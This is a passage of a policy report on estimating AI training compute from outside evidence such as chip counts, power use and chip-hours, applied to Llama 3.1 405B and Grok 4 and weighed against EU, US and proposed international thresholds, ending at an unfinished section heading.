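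The factors are steps of half a power of ten, so an estimate that is off by a factor slightly above 10 gets the same label as one that is off by a factor of 30. The analysts choose the label by looking at which parts of an estimate are uncertain and by how much, rather than by checking a record of past errors. A single label covers a model's training compute, parameter count and amount of training data, and describes the most uncertain of the three. A model with well-known compute could therefore be labeled Speculative because nobody outside the company knows how much data it was trained on.

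The formula gives the invented site a factor of 4.3, which falls within the Likely band. Epoch AI's rules would probably make the estimate Speculative, since the observer guessed both the hardware and the duration. The formula would give a factor of 31 only if the share were uncertain by a factor of about 27. That is too pessimistic for a site known to be training a large model, but it may not be for a company's whole fleet.

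#### Comparing two methods on 23 models

Erben and colleagues compared hardware estimates with operation counts for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4, with a spread of ±0.68. If that spread is a standard deviation, most pairs are within about a factor of 2. They also cite an earlier comparison in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of 2, even though the analysts had to guess some inputs.

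A regression between the two sets of estimates has an R² of 0.897, so one set accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. But R² is a poor guide to the error for a single model. When models differ in size by factors of thousands, two sets of estimates can have a high R² even if they often disagree by a factor of 2 or 3.

For an observer of a building, 1.4 is closer to a minimum than to a typical error, because the comparison doesn't test guesses about the power, chip type or share. The difference mostly reflects utilization and what each method counts.

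Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators combine the two estimates by taking the harmonic mean, which leans toward the lower one. For estimates of 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP, the harmonic mean is 1.8e25, while the geometric mean is 3.2e25. The geometric mean seems the better choice, because it treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. A developer who understated one estimate would lower the harmonic mean by more than the geometric mean.

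### A test on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published unusually full details of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, so this model can show how the estimate changes as an observer knows less. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute as 3.8e25 FLOP. This matches the simple operation count:

6 × 405e9 parameters × 15.6e12 tokens = 3.8e25 FLOP

The table starts from four different observations. It uses Nvidia's figure of 989e12 FLOP/s for the H100's peak BF16 performance and assumes 40% utilization. Where no chip-hours are given, it also assumes 90 days of training.

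| What the observer knows | Estimate | Compared with 3.8e25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30.84 million chip-hours | 4.4e25 FLOP | 1.2 times |
| 16,384 chips in the run | 5.0e25 FLOP | 1.3 times |
| 24,576 chips in the cluster | 7.6e25 FLOP | 2.0 times |
| 350,000 H100s in the company's plans | 1.1e27 FLOP | 28 times |

The chip-hours come from the model card. Nvidia's copy gives a total of 39.3 million H100-hours for the three Llama 3.1 models. The technology site Collabnix lists 1.46 million for the smallest, 7.0 million for the middle one and 30.84 million for the 405B model, which add up to the same total. An observer who mistook the total for the 405B model's hours would get 5.6e25 FLOP, or 1.5 times the published compute.

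The assumed utilization is close to what Meta reported, which was 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% during training on very long texts. But dividing 3.8e25 operations by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in 30.84 million chip-hours gives only 35%. Restarts probably explain little of this gap. Chip failures interrupted training about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they lowered utilization by only 1%.

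A more likely explanation is that the 3.8e25 FLOP figure leaves out attention. The estimate from chip-hours is only 8% above Erben and colleagues' detailed count of 4.06e25 FLOP. The chip-hours may also include some fine-tuning.

In the second row, the 90 days are almost exactly right, since Epoch AI's table of training runs gives 89. The chip count is too high because Meta used up to 16,384 chips, but not always that many. Over 89 days, 30.84 million chip-hours is an average of about 14,400 chips.

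The 24,576 chips are the whole cluster, in eight groups of 3,072. Meta's engineers used at most two thirds of it for this run. Someone who started from the building's power instead would need to identify about 36 MW of IT power, and any error in that figure would be in addition to the factor of 2.

The last row uses Meta's announced goal of 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. The model came out in July, so many of those chips weren't available for the run. Even if all of them had been, the run would have taken only 4% of their chip-time over 90 days. The earlier example of a developer's whole fleet assumed that final training runs take 5% of a company's computing over a full year. The same assumption here gives 2.2e26 FLOP, which is still almost six times too high.

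All four estimates are too high, mainly because of the assumption that every chip worked on the training run. This assumption can cause an overestimate but never an underestimate, and the error grows as the observer's figure includes more chips that did other work.

### The same test on a newer model

Llama 3.1 405B is a favorable example because the assumptions of 40% utilization and a 90-day run happen to fit it. Reflection's Beam, from 2026, is a harder test. Its operation count is 3.3e24 FLOP, and Reflection published the number of chips and the length of the run. The table applies the same two assumptions to Beam, with the BF16 peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s that Reflection used.

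| What the observer knows | Estimate | Compared with 3.3e24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million chip-hours | 1.0e25 FLOP | 3.1 times |
| 6,144 chips in the run | 4.3e25 FLOP | 13 times |
| About 10,500 chips, used later for reinforcement learning | 7.3e25 FLOP | 22 times |

Even with exact chip-hours, the estimate in the first row is slightly outside the factor of 3 that Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows. All of that error comes from utilization, which was about 13% over the full run, including restarts. In the second row, assuming that the run lasted 90 days instead of the actual 22 multiplies the error by 4.

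With factors of 1.7 each for utilization and duration, the formula predicts that an estimate from the number of chips should be within a factor of 2.1 of the true value. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is within that range, but the one for Beam is far outside it. Two models are too few to show how often the formula fails. The method is also partly circular, because the assumption of 90 days comes from runs above 1e25 FLOP, so an observer who uses it has already assumed that the run is large. Beam's run was well below the EU's threshold, but assuming 90 days gives an estimate of four times the threshold.

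### Grok 4, where the developer disclosed little

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from SpaceXAI (then called xAI), as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. SpaceXAI has not published a figure. Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours from what was known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how much the company had scaled it up. Epoch AI's analysts warn that the company's public statements are often vague and that both the chip-hour and FLOP estimates are very uncertain.

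Errors in the Grok 3 estimate carry over to the Grok 4 estimate. Grok 3's total of 3.5e26 FLOP is also an outside estimate. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 1e26 FLOP.

The increase from one model to the next is harder to estimate. xAI said it used 10 times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. An outsider can't convert this ratio into FLOP without knowing how much xAI used for Grok 3. Suppose pre-training took 3.5e26 FLOP for both models. Grok 4's total would be 3.9e26 FLOP if reinforcement learning for Grok 3 took 1% of that amount, and 7.0e26 if it took 10%. "Computing power" could also mean chip-hours, which produce fewer operations in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

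Even if the 246 million chip-hours are exactly right, the training compute depends on the utilization:

| How the chips performed | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 29% of the FP8 peak, or 57% of the BF16 peak | 5.0e26 FLOP |
| 40% of the BF16 peak, as assumed for Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5e26 FLOP |
| 35% of the BF16 peak, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1e26 FLOP |
| Half the hours at 40% of the BF16 peak, half at 10% for reinforcement learning | 2.2e26 FLOP |

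The 10% in the last row is the geometric mean of the 5–20% range that Epoch AI assumed for reinforcement learning at other companies, and the equal split is illustrative. Reaching 5e26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours would require running at 57% of the BF16 peak, well above the published values for Meta and DeepSeek.

Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million. The analysts calculated both figures from the same 246 million chip-hours, so neither is independent support for the estimate. They calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices and from the value the hardware lost plus electricity, and got $490 million each time. This agreement supports their prices but can't reveal an error in the chip-hours, which would change both results by the same factor. A meter reading from the site or an invoice would be an independent check.

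If Grok 4 is treated as a Speculative case, its 90% range is 1.6e25 to 1.6e28 FLOP. The company's computing capacity rules out the upper end. At the same utilization, 1.6e28 FLOP would take about 7.6 billion H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI was using 620,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, five months after Grok 4 came out. Even with all of those chips devoted to it, the training would have taken 1.4 years. The lower end is also doubtful, because it would mean that Grok 4 used less training compute than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained a year earlier on about 16,000 chips.

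## What the thresholds are and what size of site each implies

Errors in an estimate matter more the closer the model is to a threshold. The 90% range for Grok 4, from 1.6e25 to 1.6e28 FLOP, is entirely above the EU's threshold of 1e25 but includes the 1e26 threshold that California and New York use.

### The European Union

The EU has two thresholds. The lower one, 1e23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not from the AI Act itself. It helps developers decide whether their model is "general-purpose", meaning it can do many different tasks, and it applies to models that generate text or speech, or that turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 1e23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data.

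Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on what it can do as well as whether it passes 1e23 FLOP. A model trained with 1e24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 1e23 FLOP can. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

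Article 51 of the Act sets the higher threshold at 1e25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk". Its developer then also has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

Further training by the same developer counts toward the higher threshold, even after release, so a model already on the market can cross 1e25.

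A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. In the notification, the developer gives the training compute to two significant figures and explains the method. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, but it has the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the 1e25 threshold as a systemic risk.

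These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on August 2, 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

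The EU amended the AI Act for the first time in July 2026. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The training compute threshold is still 1e25 FLOP in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026.

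The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Act's scientific panel of independent experts met in November to plan its first work. The topics listed in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* include cyber risk and loss of control, but not the threshold.

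### How accurate a developer's estimate must be

In the developer's best judgment, the estimate has to be accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". A report of 1.2e25 FLOP therefore means that the true value should be between 8.4e24 and 1.56e25, which leaves open whether the model passed 1e25. In general, a report is ambiguous if

**threshold ÷ 1.3 < reported estimate < threshold ÷ 0.7**

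or between 0.77 and 1.43 times the threshold. At 1e25, that is from 7.7e24 to 1.43e25 FLOP. For an outside estimate with the error factor of 4.3 calculated for the invented site, the ambiguous range would be 2.3e24 to 4.3e25.

The duty to notify depends on the estimate, so a developer whose model took 1.28e25 FLOP could estimate 9.9e24, stay within the margin and not notify. This effectively raises the threshold by up to 30% for developers who estimate low. Doing so on purpose breaks the rule, because the figure has to be the developer's best judgment. The Commission also expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

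A developer can usually meet the 30% requirement by counting operations. This is harder before training, when plans can still change, which is one reason the Commission allows a margin. A hardware estimate based on an assumed utilization may well miss the requirement, as the Commission's own figure for Model H may have.

### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. The law covers a company as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute.

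Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike in the EU, developers don't have to send the state an estimate of training compute. They calculate it themselves to work out whether the law applies.

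New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses a threshold of 1e26 operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also required that the model's computing cost more than $100 million. Lawmakers later replaced that condition with California's $500 million revenue threshold, so New York no longer has to determine what a training run cost. Illinois also has a compute threshold, in SB 315.

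There is no federal threshold now, but there have been two in the past. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 1e26 operations, or more than 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required owners to report any cluster in a single data center with internal connections over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 1e20 operations per second.

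The capacity threshold didn't depend on what the owner used the chips for, so an inspector wouldn't have needed to know the utilization, duration or share. But the order didn't name a number format. Reaching 1e20 FLOP/s takes 50,500 H100s at their FP8 peak or 101,000 at their BF16 peak. The invented site would have been above the threshold in either format, with 2.4e20 FLOP/s in FP8 or 1.2e20 in BF16. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take 39 days to train a model with 1e26 FLOP at 30% utilization, so the order's two main numbers are reasonably consistent.

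President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The other federal threshold was in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days. It would have put controls on models above 1e26 FLOP, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### A proposed international ban

All of these laws allow developers to go above the threshold if they accept certain duties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would instead forbid large training runs:

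| What the draft covers | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 1e24 FLOP | banned above this |
| Additional training of an existing model | 1e23 FLOP | banned above this |
| Training a model | 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | allowed under monitoring |
| A cluster of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | only in monitored facilities above this |

The ban would set a limit well below the compute used to train today's largest models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3e24 FLOP, over three times the limit, and training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the limit.

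The limit on clusters is low because even a small cluster can reach 1e24 FLOP given enough time. Sixteen H100s running at 30% of their FP8 peak would take 3.3 years. If clusters of 200 chips were allowed to go unmonitored, an owner could break the ban in just over three months, and inspectors would have no right to visit.

### The smallest site for each threshold

To find out how large a site has to be, we can solve the hardware formula for the number of chips:

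**chips = threshold ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilization)**

For the EU's 1e25 FLOP, a 90-day run on H100s at 30% of the FP8 peak needs

1e25 ÷ (1.979e15 × 7.8e6 × 0.3) ≈ 2,200 chips.

The table covers four amounts of training compute, with the same IT power per chip as before (1.45 kW for an H100 and 2.09 kW for a B200). The rent is for the H100s, at the March 2026 one-year contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour.

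| Training compute | H100s | IT power | Rent | B200s | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 220 | 0.3 MW | $1.1 million | 86 | 0.2 MW |
| 1e25 FLOP (EU) | 2,200 | 3 MW | $11 million | 860 | 1.8 MW |
| 1e26 FLOP (California, New York) | 22,000 | 31 MW | $110 million | 8,600 | 18 MW |
| 1e27 FLOP | 220,000 | 315 MW | $1.1 billion | 86,000 | 180 MW |

A dozen GB200 NVL72 servers are enough to reach the EU's threshold, and little more than one is enough to reach MIRI's limit. The hypothetical site, with about 670 of these servers, would pass 1e24 FLOP in under four hours, 1e26 in 16 days and 1e27 in 161 days.

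A developer with more time can use a smaller site. The legal thresholds apply to total compute, however long a run takes, so a year-long run could reach 1e25 FLOP on about 530 H100s, which need less than 1 MW. Lower utilization requires more chips. At the 17% utilization that DeepSeek-V3 achieved, every chip count in the table would be about 1.7 times as high. At the utilization of Reflection's Beam over its whole run, 1e26 FLOP would take about 45,000 B200s instead of 8,600.

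Each new generation of chips can also shrink the site needed to reach a threshold. The table compares three generations for the EU's threshold, again at 30% of peak for 90 days. The A100, from 2020, doesn't support FP8, so its row uses the BF16 peak of 312e12 FLOP/s. Its IT power assumes a TDP of 400 W and the same overheads as for the H100.

| Chip | Number of chips for 1e25 FLOP | IT power |
|---|---|---|
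| A100, BF16 | 13,700 | 11 MW |
| H100, FP8 | 2,200 | 3 MW |
| B200, FP8 | 860 | 1.8 MW |

From the A100 to the B200, the number of chips needed fell by a factor of 16 and the power by a factor of 6. Power fell less because each newer chip draws more. Part of the gain comes from the shorter number format, which helps only developers who train in FP8. The B300 does not continue the decline, because its FP8 peak is the same as the B200's.

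As chips improve, a fixed FLOP threshold can therefore be reached at smaller and more numerous sites. A 2020 rule to inspect only sites above 10 MW would have covered a 90-day run of 1e25 FLOP on A100s but would miss the same run on B200s. A limit in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents adjusts automatically because it allows fewer of the faster chips. For example, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to six B200s.

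### How many models exceed the thresholds

In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 1e25 FLOP and two above 1e26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). To forecast how these numbers will grow, the paper projects the total computing used for AI, assumes that 30–40% of it will go to training released models, and divides that part among models of different sizes as it was divided in 2017–2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

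| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 1e26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 1e27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The assumed 30–40% is much higher than the roughly 7% of its computing budget that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. The gap doesn't seem to have distorted the starting point, since the method gives 23 models above 1e25 at the end of 2024 and Epoch AI's data had 24. But this agreement is a weak test, because the analysts had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

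Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method that starts from investment in the largest training run. It forecast about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the median is 235, and the two scenarios give 61 and 528. The median assumes a single training cluster will cost $200 billion by then.

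Both forecasts are based on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes most of the largest models but misses many smaller ones. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above the EU's lower threshold of 1e23, but only 156 of them counted as notable. On the other hand, some models in the forecasts may never be on sale in the EU or in an American state with a threshold.

The forecasts for 2026 are hard to check because the developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, at 1.5e26 FLOP but considers anything from 5e25 to 2e26 probable. It labels the estimate Speculative, meaning that the 90% range extends a factor of 31 either way, so the lower end is below even the EU's threshold. If many models have estimates this uncertain, a count of those above 1e26 FLOP could be wrong by a large fraction.

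The compute used for the largest training runs seems to have grown more slowly than the trend. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest language models had grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, a model with 2.5e27 FLOP should have followed a year after Grok 4, which used 5e26, but Grok 4 was still the largest known model in July 2026. One reason is that GPT-5's training run was smaller. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 1e27 FLOP if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern of much larger models. GPT-6 Astra may have passed 1e27 FLOP since, if its run on 100,000 GPUs lasted well over two months at good utilization. Zero or one model above 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026 would still be within Kumar and Manning's interval.

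If growth returns to fivefold per year, the largest run will become ten times as large every 17 months, and a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are far from the most advanced. Kumar and Manning therefore also consider a threshold that moves with the largest model. In their median forecast, a rule for all new models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would also release models from the rules as others overtake them, even though they are no less dangerous. The regulator would also need a good estimate of the largest run's compute, and the estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain by more than the factor of ten between the threshold and the largest run.

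## Whether the estimates can enforce a threshold

The range of an outside estimate often includes values on both sides of a compute threshold. The estimate for the invented site has a 90% error factor of 4.3, so there is a 5% chance that the true value is less than the estimate divided by 4.3. With that error factor, an observer who wants to be 95% sure that a run crossed 1e26 FLOP needs an estimate above 4.3e26 FLOP.

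For other levels of certainty, if the errors are log-normal,

**chance that the run crossed the threshold = Φ(1.645 × ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ ln f)**

where *f* is the 90% error factor and Φ(z) is the part of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its center.

For the invented site, suppose the observer's best guess for the share is a quarter. The estimate is then a quarter of 5.6e26, or 1.4e26 FLOP:

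- ln(1.4e26 ÷ 1e26) = 0.34
- 1.645 × 0.34 ÷ ln 4.3 = 0.38
- Φ(0.38) = 65%

The run is about 65% likely to be above the 1e26 threshold that California and New York use. It is 99.9% likely to be above the EU's 1e25, because the estimate is 14 times that threshold.

| Estimate ÷ threshold | Chance of crossing, error factor 4.3 | Chance of crossing, error factor 2.6 (share known) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
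| 0.25 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 78% | 88% |
| 4 | 94% | 99% |
| 10 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

These percentages assume that a training run took place. If there is a 30% chance that the site only served customers, the chance of a run above 1e26 falls from 65% to 45%, and the chance of one above 1e25 falls from 99.9% to 70%. A better estimate of the site's power or chip count can't raise either chance above 70%, because the remaining doubt is about what the chips were doing.

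The 65% also assumes that runs of every size are equally common on a logarithmic scale, but smaller runs are more common. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, 77 models are above 1e25 FLOP and 24 are above 1e26, so the number falls by a factor of 3.2 when the compute rises tenfold. If the site's run comes from a similar population, the chance that it crossed 1e26 drops to 47%.

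### False alarms and misses

A regulator that acts on estimates can make two kinds of mistake. It can treat a run below the threshold as if it were above (a false alarm), or a run above the threshold as if it were below (a miss). It can reduce one kind by accepting more of the other.

In the same forecast, 53 models are trained with between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP, and 22 with between 1e26 and 1e27. The table shows how many of these models a regulator would put on the wrong side of the 1e26 threshold, if an outsider could estimate each model's compute within a factor of 4.3 and the models were spread evenly within each range on a logarithmic scale.

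| The regulator acts if the estimate is above | False alarms among the 53 | Misses among the 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3e26 FLOP | fewer than 1 | 13 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 8 | 3 |
| 2.3e25 FLOP | 32 | fewer than 1 |

A rule that requires 95% certainty would miss most of the models in the upper group. The chance of missing a model falls as its training compute rises further above the threshold. The estimate for a run that really took 2e26 FLOP would fall below the trigger of 4.3e26 about 81% of the time, and the estimate for a run of 1e27 FLOP would do so about 17% of the time.

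Both kinds of mistake become more common as more models fall near the threshold. The median forecast for the end of 2028 puts 84 models in the lower range and 54 in the upper one. With a trigger of 1e26, that would mean about 13 false alarms and 8 misses.

The best row of the table depends on what happens after an alarm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for rules that only require a developer to register, since a false alarm then gives a company some extra paperwork. Under a ban, a false alarm could mean accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

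### As proof of a violation

Outside estimates are weak evidence that a developer near the threshold has crossed it. With a share of a quarter, the hypothetical site would have to be about three times as large, with 430 MW of facility power, before an observer could be 95% sure that its run had crossed 1e26.

It would be hard to prove that even Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, crossed the threshold of 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used 5e26 FLOP, five times the threshold. If that estimate has the error factor of 31 that goes with a Speculative label, the chance that Grok 4 crossed the threshold is only 78%.

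In the EU and California, crossing the threshold is legal but brings duties, and a developer breaks the law only by neglecting them. The regulator would have to show which model came out of the run, who trained it and what that company did or didn't report, and a photograph of cooling fans can't establish any of these.

Under the ban that MIRI proposes, training a model with more than 1e24 FLOP would itself be a violation. The estimate for the invented site is 140 times that limit, so the only real question would be whether its chips trained a model at all. But a government that wanted to break the ban would have no reason to use such a large site.

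### As an upper bound

It is easier to show that a site could not have crossed a threshold than to show that it did, because the upper bound can be calculated from the chips' peak speed and the time available, without knowing the utilization, how long the training run lasted or what share of the site's chips it used.

About 630 B200s, with 1.3 MW of IT power, would need a full year at their FP8 peak to reach 1e26 FLOP. A regulator could therefore conclude that no smaller site crossed the threshold alone within a year, as long as its owner doesn't train in FP4. If the regulator also accepts that no run exceeds 30% of the FP8 peak, the limit rises to about 2,100 B200s and 4.4 MW.

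The method can almost never rule out that a training run crossed the EU's threshold of 1e25 operations, because a single GB200 NVL72 server could perform 1.1e25 operations in a year at its peak. At 30% utilization, the server would take over two and a half years to reach the threshold, but the 30% is a prediction about how the owner uses the server, and the threshold has no time limit.

An owner can lower the bound by showing what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "compute accounting". The owner declares each use of the chips, and inspectors check the declarations, partly by rerunning some of the work. They then subtract the verified work from the most the site could have done. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, they can rule one out at that site.

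The invented site could perform at most 1.9e27 operations in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 1e26 operations, its owner would have to account for about 95% of that. If the inspectors accept 30% utilization as the maximum, the limit falls to 5.6e26 operations, and the owner has to account for 82% of them.

Even an honest owner may declare less compute than the chips performed, because chips repeat some operations to save memory. In an example from the same work, an owner declares a run of 1e25 FLOP but the chips performed 1.5e25. An inspector who measured the chips' operations could mistake the difference for hidden training.

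Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power metering alone puts only a weak limit on how much computation an owner could hide, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

### As a way to decide whom to ask

A regulator doesn't need proof to question a developer, so it can set a low trigger for inquiries, such as the 2.3e25 FLOP in the table, and use the developers' answers to rule out false alarms. The invented site would easily meet that trigger.

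The weakness of this approach is that the regulator can only ask about sites it knows about. Epoch AI estimates that its data center list covered 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The list is mostly limited to sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. Its analysts say they may have missed many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of computing.

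Analysts often need a tip before they can find a site. In one case, they learned from press reports that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and then that some were in Madison County. Satellite images of the county showed a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings like those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 MW. Below that, a data center is harder to tell from other buildings, there are more buildings to check, and fewer people work at the site who could talk about it. Comparing these limits with the size of site that a 90-day run needs shows where the gaps are:

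| Threshold | IT power for a 90-day run | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP | 180–315 MW | probably, and it may already be on Epoch AI's list |
| 1e26 FLOP | 18–31 MW | satellites can show it, but it may not be on any list |
| 1e25 FLOP | 1.8–3 MW | often not from satellite images |
| 1e24 FLOP | 0.2–0.3 MW | hardly |

Estimates that start from companies cover more of the world's chips than estimates that start from buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. If those 3.4 million chips were all H100s, they could support about 150 simultaneous 90-day runs of 1e26 FLOP each.

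A regulator hardly needs an estimate to know that it should ask the largest developers, since a company with a million H100-equivalents has almost certainly trained a model above 1e25 FLOP. Estimates matter more for smaller developers, whose sites are also the least likely to be on a list. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator also look at the models, and investigate further if one performs unusually well for the compute its developer reported.

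### As a check on a declaration

An outside estimate can show that a developer's declared figure is implausible. Suppose the developer at the invented site declares 9e24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. The outside estimate of 1.4e26 is 16 times as high, and an overestimate that large should happen only about one time in a thousand. If the developer declares 9e25, just under California's threshold, the estimate is 1.6 times as high, which is too small a gap to show that the declared figure is implausible.

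Even in the first case, the developer might be telling the truth, because the site could have trained several smaller models or spent the 90 days on experiments. But the regulator would know what to ask for next, such as a record of the jobs that ran on the chips.

Erben and colleagues apply a similar test to the developer's own figures. They want developers to report both a hardware estimate and an operation count. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 between the two, or a conflict with the developer's other disclosures, as evidence that the developer hasn't complied. The margin has to be wide because honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2. Model H would pass, since the figures from its hours and its likely token count differed by a factor of 3.

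A developer who falsifies both calculations in the same way would also pass, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reports can't detect fraud. For direct verification, a regulator or trusted third party would need access to the hardware. The comparison still makes a false report harder to write, because each additional figure has to fit the others.

Energy is a useful third figure. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, along with its compute and training time. Suppose a developer declares 9e24 FLOP on B200s, and its computers used 20 GWh. At the invented site's actual 9.6e11 FLOP per joule, that energy would be enough for 6.9e25 FLOP. At the much lower utilization of Reflection's Beam, it would still be enough for 1.3e25 FLOP. The developer would have to explain what else used the energy or change the energy figure too, and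 a utility may have a record of the actual consumption.

### Which inside records help most

An outsider is most uncertain about the share, so the most useful records connect chips to a particular run. The table shows how the invented site's error factor would change if the regulator obtained different records. The last column assumes the estimate stays at 1.4e26 FLOP.

| Record | What remains uncertain | Error factor | Chance above 1e26 |
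|---|---|---|---|
| None | all inputs | 4.3 | 65% |
| Energy meter | chip type, format and utilization, share | 3.6 | 67% |
| Cloud bill | format and utilization, part of the share | 2.4 | 74% |
| Chip-hours of the run | format and utilization | 1.7 | 85% |

#### Energy meters

With a meter, the regulator no longer has to estimate a site's power use, but still has to guess how much of the energy went to the training run. Power use that rises when the chips calculate and falls when they wait might show that the site was training, but an owner could hide this pattern with a battery that charges while the chips wait and discharges while they calculate. Owners may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the pattern would then appear in the power flowing in and out of the battery, so the regulator would need a second meter there.

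#### Cloud bills

A company that rents out chips knows how many each customer had, of which type, and for how long. Erben and colleagues consider it evidence of a large training run when a customer has tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks. The bill doesn't show whether the customer also used the chips for experiments or inference, so it gives only an upper bound on the run's compute. The error factor of 2.4 assumes, for illustration, that the regulator can guess the run's share of the rented chip-time to within a factor of 2.

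Cloud records have other gaps. A developer can split a run between several providers. Google and other companies that train models in their own data centers have no outside provider to contradict them. The EU's legal right to demand these records is also unclear, and about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers to confirm the figures as proof of compliance.

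#### Chip-hour logs

The software that assigns jobs to chips records how many chips each job used and when it started and stopped. With these logs, a regulator no longer needs to estimate the power, chip type, duration or share. The utilization is still uncertain, and for Beam that alone led to a threefold error. But the developer keeps the logs, so an inspector who suspects fraud has to check them against something the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud bill or an electricity meter.

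#### The developer's calculation

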